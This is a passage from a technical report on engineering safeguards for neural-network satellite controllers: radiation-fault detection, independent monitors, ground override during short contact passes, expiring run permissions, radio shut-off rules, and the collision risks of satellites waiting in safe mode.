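| Running the model twice | Errors that affect only one run | Damage that both runs share | Double the computing |
| Test input with a known answer | Lasting faults that affect that input | Brief faults, and faults that other inputs would reveal | One extra run per test |

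Error-correcting memory commonly adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It can correct one flip in a word and detect two. But the memory may correct only the copy that it sends to the processor and leave the stored word wrong. The processor's own memory in the Polish test worked this way, and it reported a correctable error at the same address in nine blocks, with a reboot in between. (Memon and colleagues can't tell whether one cell stayed bad or particles hit it repeatedly.)

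Scrubbing deals with this by reading through the memory at intervals and writing back the corrected words before a second flip arrives. If flips hit a word at a rate $\lambda$ and the software scrubs it every $T$ seconds, the rate at which two flips meet in the same word is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 T.$$

Scrubbing ten times as often therefore makes these double errors ten times rarer. The anomaly stays in a known place, so software could scrub more often on the orbits that cross it.

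Checking a small network's weights against a checksum takes little computation. InnoCube's network has about 11,000 parameters if its layers are fully connected, or 44 kilobytes at 32 bits each, and a computer could check them every few seconds. A language model takes up gigabytes, so operators would check it less often and accept wrong answers between checks. When a satellite trains its own model, as Edge Node Lite did, a checksum made after training will match the weights even if a bit flip during training corrupted them.

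Running the model twice would not have caught the 39 birds, because a second run would probably have given "bird" too. The software has to reload the weights between runs or do the second run on a separate chip. Google's satellite can power only one chip at a time, so it would have to reload the weights and halve its output. A small controller has time for two runs every second. The comparison also needs a tolerance if the processor doesn't always add numbers in the same order, because rounding then differs slightly.

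Large models can use a cheaper check inside the calculation. Most of their work consists of multiplying matrices, and if $C = AB$, the column sums of $C$ must equal the column sums of $A$ multiplied by $B$:

$$\mathbf{1}^T C = (\mathbf{1}^T A)\,B.$$

This check needs only one extra row of multiplications. It misses two errors in the same column that cancel out, and any weight that was already wrong when the software added up the columns. It also doesn't cover the steps between multiplications. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* compares more elaborate codes that can correct some errors as well as detect them.

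Memon and colleagues recommend test inputs and checksums, followed by recovery in stages, which starts with reloading the model and restarts more of the system if the next test fails. They did not try these measures in the beam. If a network steers the satellite, the first stage should also hand control to the backup, because the network may be sending bad commands during the reload.

### Where the monitor should run

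All of these methods reduce the number of bad commands, but some will still get through. The monitor must still work when they do, so the European handbook recommends that it share as little hardware with the model as possible. A separate processor is practical because the monitor is small. The braking formula in the Sun example takes only a few multiplications, which a slow radiation-tolerant processor can do many times a second.

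*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends deciding for each function whether it needs hardened hardware or can run on commercial chips with checks around them. By that reasoning, the survival monitor and the simplest backup controller belong on the hardened processor. A performance monitor like BetterNet may have to run on the same hardware as the network, where radiation could corrupt both.

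Edge Node Lite already had a good place for a monitor. The radiation-tolerant microcontroller that switched the Jetson on and off also relayed the Jetson's attitude commands to the control board. The missing check on attitude targets could have run on that microcontroller, and it would still have worked if a particle had corrupted the Jetson.

The monitor should not share a processor with the model. If it ran on the host server in Google's tests, the combined failure rates of the server's processor and memory imply that it would go down with the server about every 17 months. A shared power switch is easier to overlook. Latch-up in the accelerator clears only when the power is cut, which would also turn off a monitor on the same switch. The monitor should also read its sensors directly, because if the accelerator processes the readings first, one bit flip can give the network and the monitor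 the same wrong data.

Separate hardware adds mass, wiring and another part that can fail. InnoCube's shared microcontroller was reasonable for short tests, but it would be a poor choice for a network that steers all year.

Radiation can flip a bit even in a monitor that runs on its own processor. Suppose the monitor stores InnoCube's limit of 20 degrees per second as a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping the highest exponent bit shrinks the limit to almost zero, so the monitor shuts the network off at once, which is only a nuisance. If the next bit flips instead, the limit rises to about $4 \times 10^{20}$ degrees per second and the monitor will never act again, though everything would look normal until the satellite began to spin. Storing three copies of each limit and taking a majority vote prevents this and takes only a few extra bytes. The monitor can also test itself by processing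 a made-up reading of 25 degrees per second, with its output disconnected, and confirming that it would have tripped.

A second monitor helps with crashes, as long as neither has failed permanently. If each crashes once a year and takes 10 minutes to recover, both will be down together about once in 26,000 years. But if one fails permanently, the satellite loses its monitoring about once a year, whenever the other crashes. In a NASA simulation of redundant equipment with made-up failure rates, Reistle and Hamlin (2026, *Modeling of Radiation Effects on Spacecraft Hardware*) likewise found that the main risk was usually a permanent failure followed by an upset in the surviving unit. The wheels should therefore accept the network's commands only while they receive a regular signal from a working monitor. Operators who permanently lose one of two monitors should consider returning to the conventional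 controller.

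## How much can ground control do when contact comes in short passes?

Through ground override, operators can stop, replace or reconfigure almost any software on a satellite in low Earth orbit, but only during a pass. Even with a pass on every orbit, a controller that issues one command a second issues about 5,000 between passes. Ground override therefore suits decisions that can wait for hours, such as whether to switch a neural network back on after a fault, and anything faster needs protection on board.

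### Travel time, waiting and diagnosis

A correction from the ground can be late because the signal takes time to travel, because the spacecraft is out of contact, or because people need time to work out what is wrong. Low orbit removes almost all of the travel time but much less of the other two delays.

| Delay | Satellite at about 500 km | Mission at Mars or Saturn |
|---|---|---|
| Signal out and back | Under 0.02 seconds | 6 to 45 minutes for Mars, over 2 hours for Saturn |
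| Wait for contact | An hour or two with good coverage, about half a day with one station | Hours to days, depending on the antenna schedule |
| Diagnosis | Minutes to days | Hours to weeks |

Short passes can cancel out the advantage of being close. Suppose a recovery takes 30 exchanges, and in each one operators send a command, look at the result and need two minutes to choose the next. They can fit five exchanges into a 10-minute pass. With a pass on every 94-minute orbit, the recovery takes six passes, or eight hours from start to finish. A probe 120 million kilometres away has a round-trip delay of 13 minutes, but if its operators have an antenna available all the time, they finish in seven and a half hours. For a probe at Saturn, with a delay of two and a half hours, the same 30 exchanges take more than three days. (Operators of distant probes save time by sending commands in batches.)

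### How many decisions fit between passes

A satellite with a 94-minute orbit and one 10-minute pass per orbit is out of contact for 84 minutes at a time. A controller that runs once a second, as InnoCube's does, makes 5,040 decisions in that gap. If the satellite misses $n$ passes in a row, the gap grows to $94(n+1) - 10$ minutes. If ground stations instead give it $k$ evenly spaced 10-minute passes per orbit, the gap shrinks to $94/k - 10$ minutes.

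| Coverage | Time out of contact | Decisions at one a second |
|---|---|---|
| A pass on every orbit | 84 minutes | 5,040 |
| One pass missed | 3 hours | 10,680 |
| Six passes missed in a row | 10.8 hours | 38,880 |
| Two passes per orbit | 37 minutes | 2,220 |
| Four passes per orbit | 13.5 minutes | 810 |

A satellite can go six orbits without contact even when nothing has failed. A single mid-latitude station might be able to contact a satellite in a polar orbit on two or three orbits in the morning and again in the evening, with long gaps in between. A station near a pole can contact it on nearly every orbit, and stations near both poles provide two passes per orbit.

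A relay satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, can fill most of the remaining gaps in contact. Relaying the signal adds about half a second to the round trip, during which the controller makes at most one decision. If the operators then take five minutes to understand an alarm, the controller makes 300 more. Laser links between satellites can carry far more data than most radio relays, which might shorten the diagnosis, though not to seconds.

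The effect each decision can have matters more than the number of decisions. Shield AI's Hivemind test averaged one approved command every seven or eight minutes. At that rate, about 11 commands would fall in an 84-minute gap, and operators could plausibly review them in advance during a pass. A network that drives InnoCube's wheels could cause a dangerous spin with about six bad commands. For that kind of controller, both 300 and 5,000 unsupervised decisions are too many. Better coverage shortens the time a satellite spends in its fallback waiting for people, but it can't replace the controller's monitor.

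### How Kepler's operators found out

NASA's Kepler space telescope followed the Earth around the Sun, and in April 2016 it was about 75 million miles away. Signals took 13 minutes to get there and back, according to Associated Press' *NASA's planet-hunting Kepler Spacecraft in emergency mode* (2016), and the telescope's operators also faced longer delays.

MessageToEagle's *NASA’s Planet-Hunting Kepler Spacecraft Is In Emergency Mode* reports that the Kepler telescope was healthy at its last regular contact on 4 April. At a scheduled contact on 7 April, operators found it in emergency mode, its lowest level of operation. NASA's statement of 8 April, reprinted in SpaceRef's *Kepler Spacecraft Enters Emergency Mode* (2016), said Kepler had entered that mode about 36 hours earlier. It had therefore probably been in emergency mode for many hours before anyone knew. If the fault had struck just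 after the contact on 4 April, it could have gone unnoticed for three days.

Scientific American's *Kepler Spacecraft in Emergency Mode* explains that emergency mode burned extra fuel. Kepler was already running low on fuel, which it needed to turn toward Earth. The engineers had to work fast because running out might have ended the mission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Engineering feat from 75 million miles aways gets Kepler back in action*. NASA declared a spacecraft emergency, which gave the team priority on the Deep Space Network, the agency's worldwide set of large antennas.

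Priority access shortened the wait for contact, but the team still had to diagnose the problem. On Sunday 10 April, they had Kepler stable with its antenna facing Earth. Only then could they download its telemetry and event history, according to Astronomy's *Kepler recovered from emergency and stable* (2016). They did not start returning it to science until 19 April, when they began reloading and confirming the tables that control where it points. Astronomy's *Mission Manager Update* (2016) gives 22 April as the date Kepler resumed work, 15 days after the team discovered the problem.

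NASA's early explanation was that a brief event had set off so many false alarms that they overwhelmed the system. SpaceRef reports that restarting the computers and subsystems appeared to clear the problem, though the investigation was still open. If NASA's explanation is right, the automatic response turned a passing disturbance into a threat to the fuel supply. A fallback that uses up a resource that can't be replaced, such as fuel, is poorly suited to holding a spacecraft until operators can intervene.

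Operators discovered that Kepler's camera was off only at a scheduled contact on 28 July, according to NASA's *Mission Manager Update* (2016). The spacecraft went back to autonomous observing on 1 August, but the team needed another contact to confirm that the observations had resumed, which it expected to do within a week.

An operator with one ground station would normally notice a fault like Kepler's on a low-orbit satellite within half a day. A small relay radio could shorten that delay by sending a one-line alert, as long as it works without the satellite pointing accurately.

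### When a pointing error cuts the link

A learned attitude controller can break the link that operators need to correct it. A dish antenna's beam is roughly $70\lambda/D$ degrees wide, where $D$ is the dish's diameter and $\lambda$ is the signal's wavelength. A half-metre dish at 8 gigahertz has a beam about 5 degrees wide, and the signal falls to half its strength when the dish is about 2.6 degrees off target. Hitomi's slow false rotation would have turned a dish that far in seven minutes. A faulty network with InnoCube's later torque limit could do so in little more than a second by turning the satellite about its long axis.

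Laser beams are far narrower. A laser terminal steers its own beam and can correct for small, slow pointing errors, but it can find the other terminal only if the satellite is already facing roughly the right way.

The usual remedy is to switch to a wide-beam emergency antenna, as in safe mode, but this spreads the same power over much more of the sky. An antenna that radiates equally in all directions delivers roughly a thousandth of the half-metre dish's signal strength. If the dish can send 10 megabits a second, the wide antenna can send about 10 kilobits, so a 10-minute pass carries 750 kilobytes instead of 750 megabytes.

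At an uplink rate of 10 kilobits a second, operators would need about 35 seconds to send a replacement for InnoCube's small network and nearly nine full passes to send a 6.5-megabyte network like Edge Node Lite's. It's much safer to keep a trusted controller on board and send only a short command to select it.

The command also has to be short because a spinning satellite can keep interrupting the link. A satellite spinning at 20 degrees per second turns once every 18 seconds. If one antenna covers half the sky, the station gets about nine seconds of signal per turn, then nine seconds of silence. A long upload would break off repeatedly, but a command of a few dozen bytes fits easily within one stretch of signal. A second antenna on the opposite side fills most of the gap.

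### Permission that expires

A time limit can stop a network even when an off command can't arrive because the receiver is broken, the antenna faces the wrong way or the ground station has lost power. A team can therefore require operators to keep renewing the network's permission to run, instead of relying on them to stop it. InnoCube's 15-minute cap on unsupervised tests is the simplest version of this because it has no renewal.

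In the 94-minute example, operators could grant permission for 100 minutes at the start of each pass. If they don't renew it, it expires six minutes into the next pass, and they can watch the conventional controller take over. They could let it expire every few weeks to test the handover. If the satellite misses a pass, the handover happens while operators are out of contact, after the network has made at most 6,000 decisions. A permission that tolerates one missed pass must last at least 188 minutes, which roughly doubles the time a bad network could stay in control.

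The timer should run outside the network's computer, since Clementine's thruster limit failed along with the software it was meant to stop. The network must also be unable to renew its own permission. A person on the ground should look at the data before renewing that permission, because if a script renews it automatically, the timer tests only whether the radio works.

The command-loss timer stays useful as a slower, more drastic step. JPL's usual setting of several days could mean dozens of missed passes in low orbit. A better setting is longer than the longest ground outage the team expects and shorter than the time the satellite can survive with a dead receiver. A storm or a network fault can take out a station for days and make every pass fail, so treating missed passes as independent understates the risk of a long outage. If each of four daily passes failed independently one time in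 ten, the satellite would miss a whole day's contact only about once in 27 years.

The network's permission can expire first, after a missed pass or two, and the satellite then switches to its conventional controller. The command-loss timer can expire later, after a day or more without a command, and the satellite then starts changing radios and computers. Operators must send a command during each pass, even one that does nothing, because listening alone does not reset the timer.

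Operators can store commands for situations they foresee. During one pass, they could schedule the radio to switch on for each of the next five passes, regardless of the network's output, and order a turn toward the Sun at a set time unless they cancel it. These commands depend on the onboard clock, which may be wrong after a restart. They can also run in unexpected circumstances, so the spacecraft should check each command's conditions before running it, as EO-1's executive did before turning the spacecraft or using the radio.

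### What should wait for people?

The satellite has to handle a fault itself if the harm would come before operators could prevent it. In the worst case, the fault begins just after a pass ends. Operators discover it at the next pass, 84 minutes later, can't finish the diagnosis during that 10-minute pass, and send the correction at the start of the following one. That takes 178 minutes, so with a pass on every orbit, the satellite has to handle anything that could harm it within about three hours. With one middle-latitude station, operators might not discover the fault for more than ten hours.

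A dangerous spin, a sensor turning toward the Sun and a falling battery voltage all need an immediate response. If a network is pointing the satellite slightly less accurately than last week, the response can wait as long as the network's limits still hold. How easily an action can be reversed also matters. The satellite can switch to the conventional controller on weak evidence because the switch is easy to reverse. Permanently abandoning a wheel or overwriting the stored network is hard to undo, so people should make those decisions unless the satellite would be lost before they could.

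Leaving a network off only reduces performance, so switching it back on can wait for people, but they may have to decide from very little data. SOHO's operators had hours of contact and still misread part of the evidence and switched off a working gyroscope. In a 10-minute pass, the team may see that the network is off and the satellite is stable without seeing what triggered the shutdown.

A full record of the network's inputs and outputs may be too large to send through the emergency antenna in one pass. Each second, InnoCube's network takes in 39 numbers and produces three. At four bytes per number, an 84-minute gap produces about 850 kilobytes of data, more than the 750 kilobytes the satellite can send during the pass in the example above. The last five minutes before a shutdown take up only 50 kilobytes, which the satellite can send in 40 seconds. The monitor should therefore save the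 data from those minutes where later data can't overwrite it, and the satellite should send it first.

Operators can also agree beforehand to treat safe and risky commands differently. Anyone on duty could be allowed to turn the network off, even on a suspicion. Turning it on again, raising a limit or disabling a monitor would require the saved record and a second person's agreement. If the pass ends before the operators have both, the satellite stays in its fallback until the next pass. This rule is reasonable only if the fallback can last that long, and Kepler's emergency mode might not have.

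### What the law requires

No international rule requires operators to be in constant contact with a satellite. Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty*, in force since 1967, makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This means that governments supervise operators, usually through licences. The article doesn't set a maximum gap between passes or specify how operators should supervise their software. Moriba Jah, an astrodynamicist, finds the article particularly interesting because satellite clusters in low orbit are growing rapidly, and he reads it as barring anyone from operating in space without authorisation.

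Radio law comes closer to requiring an off switch. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency that oversees the use of radio frequencies, and its Radio Regulations have treaty force. To stop interference with other users, Rule 22.1, in ITU's *Space services*, requires space stations to have devices for "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" whenever the regulations call for it. In a January 2003 circular, ITU warned that designers might not be systematically including these devices.

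In this rule, "space station" means radio equipment. ITU's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023), the Dutch government's copy of the regulations now in force, defines a station as the transmitters, receivers and accessory equipment needed for a radio service. A satellite could therefore comply with rule 22.1 by stopping its transmissions on command while a faulty network kept turning it.

On 22 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a new Part 100 to replace Part 25 of its satellite rules (*Space Modernization for the 21st Century*, 2026). The duty to have a radio shut-off hardly changes. The old section 25.207 (*Cessation of emissions*, Code of Federal Regulations) required space stations to be able to stop transmitting by means such as "battery life, timing devices, ground command". The new section 100.202(b) keeps that list and extends the duty to ground stations.

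The FCC's wording accepts a timer, which can shut down a transmitter without a working receiver. The ITU rule requires the satellite to stop transmitting immediately on command, which a timer alone can't ensure. The American rule for amateur satellites, section 97.207 in eCFR's *Space station*, is closer to the ITU's. It requires that they be able to stop transmitting by telecommand whenever the FCC orders it. A satellite with both a timer and a command receiver satisfies either approach and is better protected than a satellite with only one.

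Part 100 also requires licensees to secure satellite commands against unauthorised use. This matters for ground override because anyone who can send the override can also misuse it. Licensees must also name collision-avoidance contacts who are available at all hours and have the authority to make operational decisions. Other operators can then reach a person, who may still have to wait for a pass to contact the satellite.

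None of these provisions covers switching off an AI controller. Using the radio shut-off to do so could make things worse, because it would cut off telemetry while leaving the controller running. The engineering advice that accompanies the radio rules is still worth applying to AI controllers. The International Amateur Radio Union's guide for builders of amateur satellites (IARU, 2019) says that good practice requires the remote shut-off to work independently of all other systems. A command that reaches the power system without passing through the flight computer, like ARMADILLO's firecode, could meet that standard for a learned controller. A government could require such a command as a condition of the licence.

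## Is it safe for a satellite in a crowded low orbit to stop and wait?

A satellite at 500 or 600 kilometres with no close neighbours can usually wait in safe mode for a week or two without much harm. Waiting becomes dangerous if the satellite is very low, if it flies within a few hundred metres of others, or if a whole fleet enters safe mode at the same time. A probe cruising between planets can wait longer than a satellite in low orbit because no air slows it down, nothing blocks the Sun and nothing is close enough to hit.

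### How long the orbit and the battery last

Even at several hundred kilometres there is enough air to slow a satellite. A circular orbit of radius $a$ shrinks at a rate of about

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\rho\,\frac{C_D A}{m}\,\sqrt{\mu a},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $A$ the area that the satellite presents to it, $m$ the satellite's mass and $C_D$ a drag coefficient, usually around 2.2. The table applies this to a 100-kilogram satellite that presents one square metre, at average solar activity.

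| Altitude (km) | Height lost per day |
|---|---|
| 200 | 25 km |
| 300 | 1.9 km |
| 500 | 50 m |
| 550 | 24 m |

At 500 kilometres, this satellite would drop about 700 metres over the 14 days that JPL typically requires, and it could regain that altitude later. At 200 kilometres, it would burn up within days.

Eclipses limit how long a satellite can wait, because it runs on its battery while in Earth's shadow. Suppose a satellite in safe mode uses slightly more energy than it collects, and its battery charge drops by 2 percentage points per orbit. If the battery starts at 80 percent and the power system cuts off at 20 percent, the satellite lasts 30 orbits, or just under two days. A test that covered only one or two orbits could easily miss such a small shortfall.

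### The February 2022 storm

On 3 February 2022, SpaceX launched 49 Starlink internet satellites into an orbit that dipped to about 210 kilometres. SpaceX starts satellites this low so that any that fail their first checks soon burn up. The next day, a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field by material from the Sun, heated the upper atmosphere and made it expand.

*Geomagnetic Storm and Recently Deployed Starlink Satellites* (SpaceRef, 2022), SpaceX's first account, reported drag up to 50 percent higher than on earlier launches. Operators commanded the satellites into a safe mode in which they flew edge-on to the air. SpaceX said the drag then kept them from leaving safe mode to raise their orbits, and that up to 40 would be lost.

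*Space Weather Environment During the SpaceX Starlink Satellite Loss in February 2022* (2022), a later study by US government scientists and SpaceX engineers, gives a different sequence. It reports that the team got only 11 of the 49 satellites into the edge-on attitude and that the other 38 fell. The safe attitude therefore seems to have worked for the satellites that reached it, and SpaceX's early account of satellites trapped in safe mode is incomplete at best. *NORAD Tracking of the February 2022 Starlink Satellites* (2023) raises the possibility that 32 satellites were lost immediately, which would fit the later study's sequence better than SpaceX's early account.

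The satellites that survived still lost altitude while they waited. One could not start raising its orbit until 7 February, by which time its highest point had dropped from about 330 kilometres to below 300. A satellite has to hold steady to thrust in the right direction, and the National Weather Service notes that the high drag had made the satellites less stable.

*The Possible Cause of the 40 SpaceX Starlink Satellite Losses* (2022) reports that several of the lost satellites had re-entered by the early hours of 7 February, less than four days after launch. The paper attributes the thicker air to electric fields that moved charged oxygen up on the day side of the Earth and down on the night side. Accounts differ on what thickened the air, but they agree that drag brought the satellites down.

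The storm was minor by space weather standards. Before launch, SpaceX had expected atmospheric density to rise by roughly half. The joint study's simulations put the rise at 50 to 125 percent between 200 and 400 kilometres. Hapgood, Liu and Lugaz (2022) point out in *SpaceX-Sailing Close to the Space Weather?* that SpaceX's launch on 21 February used an initial orbit at 300 kilometres and carried 46 satellites instead of 49. Air at 300 kilometres is normally about a tenth as dense as at 210, so carrying three fewer satellites allowed a much longer wait.

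A storm warning may also come too late to trigger a low-drag attitude. *Loss of 12 Starlink Satellites Due to Pre-conditioning of Intense Space Weather* (2024) examines 12 satellites that fell from orbit around the time of the much larger storm of May 2024. Most of them began to sink faster before the storm arrived, probably because solar flares and ultraviolet light had already heated the atmosphere. A better trigger is the satellite's own drag, which it can measure by satellite navigation. But flying edge-on may turn the solar panels away from the Sun, so a very low satellite may have to choose between keeping its orbit and keeping its battery charged.

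### When one satellite stops dodging

Starlink satellites plan and carry out most of their own collision avoidance. SpaceX (2026) reported to the FCC in July that the fleet made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to the end of May, or one every 76 seconds. The newer satellites averaged 46 a year each. *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) puts the fleet's total for the year to the end of May at more than 355,000.

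Most of these manoeuvres were very cautious. SpaceX moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. It has also lowered its threshold over time, so the rising number of manoeuvres is a poor measure of how much the danger has grown. De Selding's *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* makes the same point about an earlier report. Many other operators still rely on analysts on call around the clock, according to the German Aerospace Center's *Collision avoidance*.

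A satellite in safe mode usually can't dodge, because it has lost either its accurate pointing or permission to fire its engine. If it needed to dodge as often as the newer Starlink satellites do, it would miss about two manoeuvres in two weeks. Missing them would add very little risk if its threshold for manoeuvring were as low as SpaceX's. A satellite without thrusters, such as the one that carried Edge Node Lite, loses no ability to dodge when it stops.

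If a satellite stops manoeuvring, though, its neighbours have to avoid it. A single Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, accounted for 1,809 Starlink manoeuvres in those six months, about ten a day. *Instability of Self-Driving Satellite Mega-Constellation* (2024) found that avoiding one outside object could trigger up to 41 more manoeuvres within Starlink.

Operators sometimes get only a few hours' warning of a close pass. Starlink describes a case from late 2025 in which another operator's satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred without notice and cut the expected distance to about 60 metres. The Starlink satellite planned a manoeuvre within an hour after the change was detected. Operators with only one mid-latitude ground station might not have been able to contact a satellite in safe mode before the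 pass.

A fallback can reduce the risk of collision without an engine. Starlink satellites can "duck" by lowering their solar panels so that only an edge faces the approaching object. This cuts the chance of a collision by at least a factor of four, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*. Ducking requires a warning and working attitude control, but no propellant.

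If the satellite never recovers, the wait lasts until drag brings it down. In a May letter to the FCC about its planned orbital data centres, SpaceX (2026) estimates that a dead satellite would take 1.2 years to fall from 550 kilometres and 1.9 years from 585. It puts the chance of a collision on the way down at between 2.7 and 7 in 10,000. SpaceX wants to put about 200,000 satellites at these altitudes. If 1 percent of them died, about one collision would be expected on the company's figures. The collision estimate leaves out the solar panels, which make up seven-eighths of each satellite's area, because SpaceX's impact tests suggest that hitting them produces little debris.

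### If every satellite stopped

Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, ask how soon to expect a possible collision if every satellite in low orbit stopped manoeuvring and lost control of its orientation. They call the answer the CRASH Clock, for Collision Realization And Significant Harm. Their method treats satellites like molecules in a gas. They divide low orbit into shells one kilometre thick, count the tracked objects in each, and add up the rates at which the objects would pass dangerously close to each other. For satellites of one kind, the rate in a shell is

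$$\Gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^2 A\,\bar{v}\,V,$$

where $n$ is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, $A$ the target area for a collision, $\bar{v}$ the average relative speed and $V$ the shell's volume. The half avoids counting each pair twice.

The calculation for Starlink's busiest altitude, 550 kilometres, uses a layer 30 kilometres thick with $n = 2\times10^{-7}$, a relative speed of 10 kilometres per second and a target area of 300 square metres, equivalent to a pass within about 10 metres. That gives 0.09 events a day, or one every 11 days, from this layer alone. The time is shorter for all of low orbit. The last column gives $P = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the Clock's value.

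| Date | CRASH Clock (days) | Chance of a possible collision within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 | 0.6 percent |
| January 2022 | 26 | 4 percent |
| June 2025 | 5.5 | 17 percent |
| May 2026 | 2.5 | 33 percent |

The trend is more reliable than any single value. The first version of the paper gave 2.8 days for June 2025, the figure reported in Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision*. The team revised the paper in response to feedback, according to the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock*, and the value for the same date is now 5.5 days.

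The target area matters even more. Two satellites that pass 10 metres apart may well miss each other. If only passes within 4.8 metres count as collisions, which is closer to the satellites' average size, the June 2025 value becomes 23 days. Thiele and colleagues defend the 10-metre distance because a Starlink satellite can be 29 metres long, and its average area understates how far it reaches when it tumbles.

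Another objection is that satellites don't fly at random, because operators deliberately space them out. The team checked this by simulating the actual orbits, and the rates of close passes matched the formula to within a factor of two. That is reassuring, but public orbit data are often wrong by a kilometre or more, so a simulation that starts from them may lose some of the spacing. The Clock also ignores debris too small to track, which would make it understate the risk.

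The 17 percent applies to low orbit as a whole. Scientific American's *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* applies it to the average satellite, which greatly overstates the individual risk. For encounters that involve Starlink, Thiele and colleagues calculate an average of about 6 days between close passes across the whole fleet of some 8,300 satellites. One Starlink satellite that stopped for two weeks would therefore have at most about a 1 in 1,800 chance of such a close pass, even if nothing else dodged it.

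Stopping is much more dangerous when many satellites do it at once, because working satellites can dodge a stopped one but two stopped satellites can't dodge each other. The number of stopped pairs grows with the square of the number of stopped satellites. If every satellite in the 550-kilometre layer stopped, a possible collision would come in about 11 days. If a random tenth of them stopped, a possible collision between two stopped satellites would come in about 1,100 days.

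Working satellites must still know where the stopped ones are to avoid them, and a geomagnetic storm can also make those positions uncertain. During three days of the May 2024 storm, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred to hold their altitude. Thiele and colleagues write that position errors in such conditions can reach several kilometres, which makes avoiding collisions largely guesswork.

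### Satellites a hundred metres apart

Google's plan for data centres in orbit would put satellites much closer together, because laser links between them carry more data over short distances. Beals describes a cluster of 81 satellites with a radius of one kilometre, at an altitude of 650 kilometres. The distance between neighbours varies from about 100 to 200 metres as they orbit. According to Google's models, the cluster would need only modest corrections, but Beals does not say what a satellite should do after a fault.

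An ordinary safe mode would be a bad choice, because small differences in speed accumulate. If a satellite's speed along its orbit changes by $\delta v$, it drifts relative to its neighbours by

$$d = 3\,T\,\delta v$$

on every orbit, where $T$ is the orbital period, about 98 minutes at this height.

| Change in speed | Drift per orbit | Time to drift 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm per second | 1.8 m | 4 days |
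| 1 mm per second | 18 m | 9 hours |
| 1 cm per second | 176 m | Just under an hour |

The turn into safe mode can start the drift. Satellites of the same design in the same attitude lose altitude at the same rate, but if one turns to face the Sun or begins to tumble, its drag changes. At average solar activity, a difference of 0.01 square metres per kilogram, or 5 square metres on a 500-kilogram satellite, would move it 100 metres in about 12 hours.

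One answer is to choose orbits that stay safe without any control. Two satellites can fly so that they are always separated vertically, sideways or both. If one drifts forward or back, it passes around the other instead of hitting it. Germany's radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X have flown a few hundred metres apart in this way since 2010.

Beals's example lacks this protection if, as his description suggests, all 81 satellites share one orbital plane. Any two of them would then be at the same height twice per orbit, with no sideways separation. In principle, the 81 satellites could use the German arrangement and, seen from behind, turn together like points on a wheel. But the Earth's bulge would gradually distort the pattern, by up to about 12 metres a day for satellites 100 metres apart, so it would stay safe for days or weeks rather than months. Starlink, a larger constellation,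 already plans some separation in advance. Its paper on crewed space stations describes designing trajectories weeks ahead to stay far from the stations, as a layer in addition to automatic avoidance.

A satellite could also leave the cluster by a planned retreat. Suppose one near the centre pushes itself sideways at 0.2 metres per second and changes its speed along the orbit by the same amount. It swings up to 190 metres out of the plane, and when it crosses the plane again 49 minutes later, it is nearly two kilometres away and outside the cluster. This takes very little propellant, but the satellite needs a working engine and must know which way it is facing. A weak electric engine providing 0.2 millimetres per second squared would take 17 minutes for each push. Operators would also have to check the route beforehand against the rest of the cluster and other traffic, since an unannounced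 manoeuvre caused the 60-metre pass in 2025.

The best immediate response is probably to keep flying in formation under a simple conventional controller. The drift usually takes hours, so this controller could run every few minutes on a slow, radiation-tolerant processor. It would need position data that does not depend on the laser links or the AI chips. If the controller loses that data, the satellite should retreat while its attitude is still known.

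A satellite that has lost its engine cannot manoeuvre, so its neighbours must move away from it. The safe state therefore has to be designed for the whole cluster, because two satellites that each followed only their own rule could retreat into the same gap. Orbits that stay safe for a few days without control would give the satellites and their operators time to coordinate a response.

### One fault on every satellite

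Suppose a company runs 1,000 satellites with the same neural network, and each network fails on average once in 1,000 days. If the failures are independent, about one satellite a day enters its fallback mode, and the operators can handle it. If all the networks share an error that one rare condition triggers, nothing happens for years and then all 1,000 fail together. The average failure rate is the same, but the second case could stop a whole orbital shell from avoiding collisions.

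Digital control systems in nuclear plants raise the same problem. According to a review cited by Grosvenor and colleagues, the main worry about simultaneous failures is software faults shared by every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs.

Shared software has caused large outages in two satellite internet networks, though neither outage involved AI. On 24 July 2025, Starlink's service went down around the world for about two and a half hours, and SpaceX blamed a failure of internal software that runs the core network. OneWeb, a smaller network, lost service for about two days from 31 December 2024. Its owner, Eutelsat, traced the fault to ground software that had not accounted for the 366th day of a leap year. Neither company reported losing control of its satellites, but the outages show that hundreds or thousands of working satellites provide no redundancy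 against an error in something they all use.

Services outside the company can be shared in this way too. In SpaceX's July report, avoidance failed to reduce the risk as intended on 22 occasions, mostly because the other object's path was poorly predicted. Three resulted from a temporary outage of Space-Track, the US military website where operators exchange orbit data and collision warnings.

A geomagnetic storm could plausibly trigger the fallback around a learned controller. It raises the drag on every satellite in a shell within a few hours, and the denser air pushes unevenly on the solar panels, creating a torque that can turn the satellite. If training never covered torques this strong, every satellite running the same network would encounter them on the same day, when tracking is least accurate.

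The monitors are usually identical as well, so a limit set slightly too tight might cause a false alarm on one satellite in calm space weather and on the whole fleet in a storm. The conventional controller that takes over pointing when the learned controller is shut off should therefore take over collision avoidance too.

### Staged updates and different backups

In a staged update, operators install new software or a new network on a few satellites first and extend it to more only if those satellites work properly. This limits the number of failures and the collision risk, since a bad update to 5 percent of a fleet leaves the other 95 percent able to dodge. The first satellites updated should be far apart, so that they don't stop next to each other. In a cluster like Google's, operators should update one satellite at a time.

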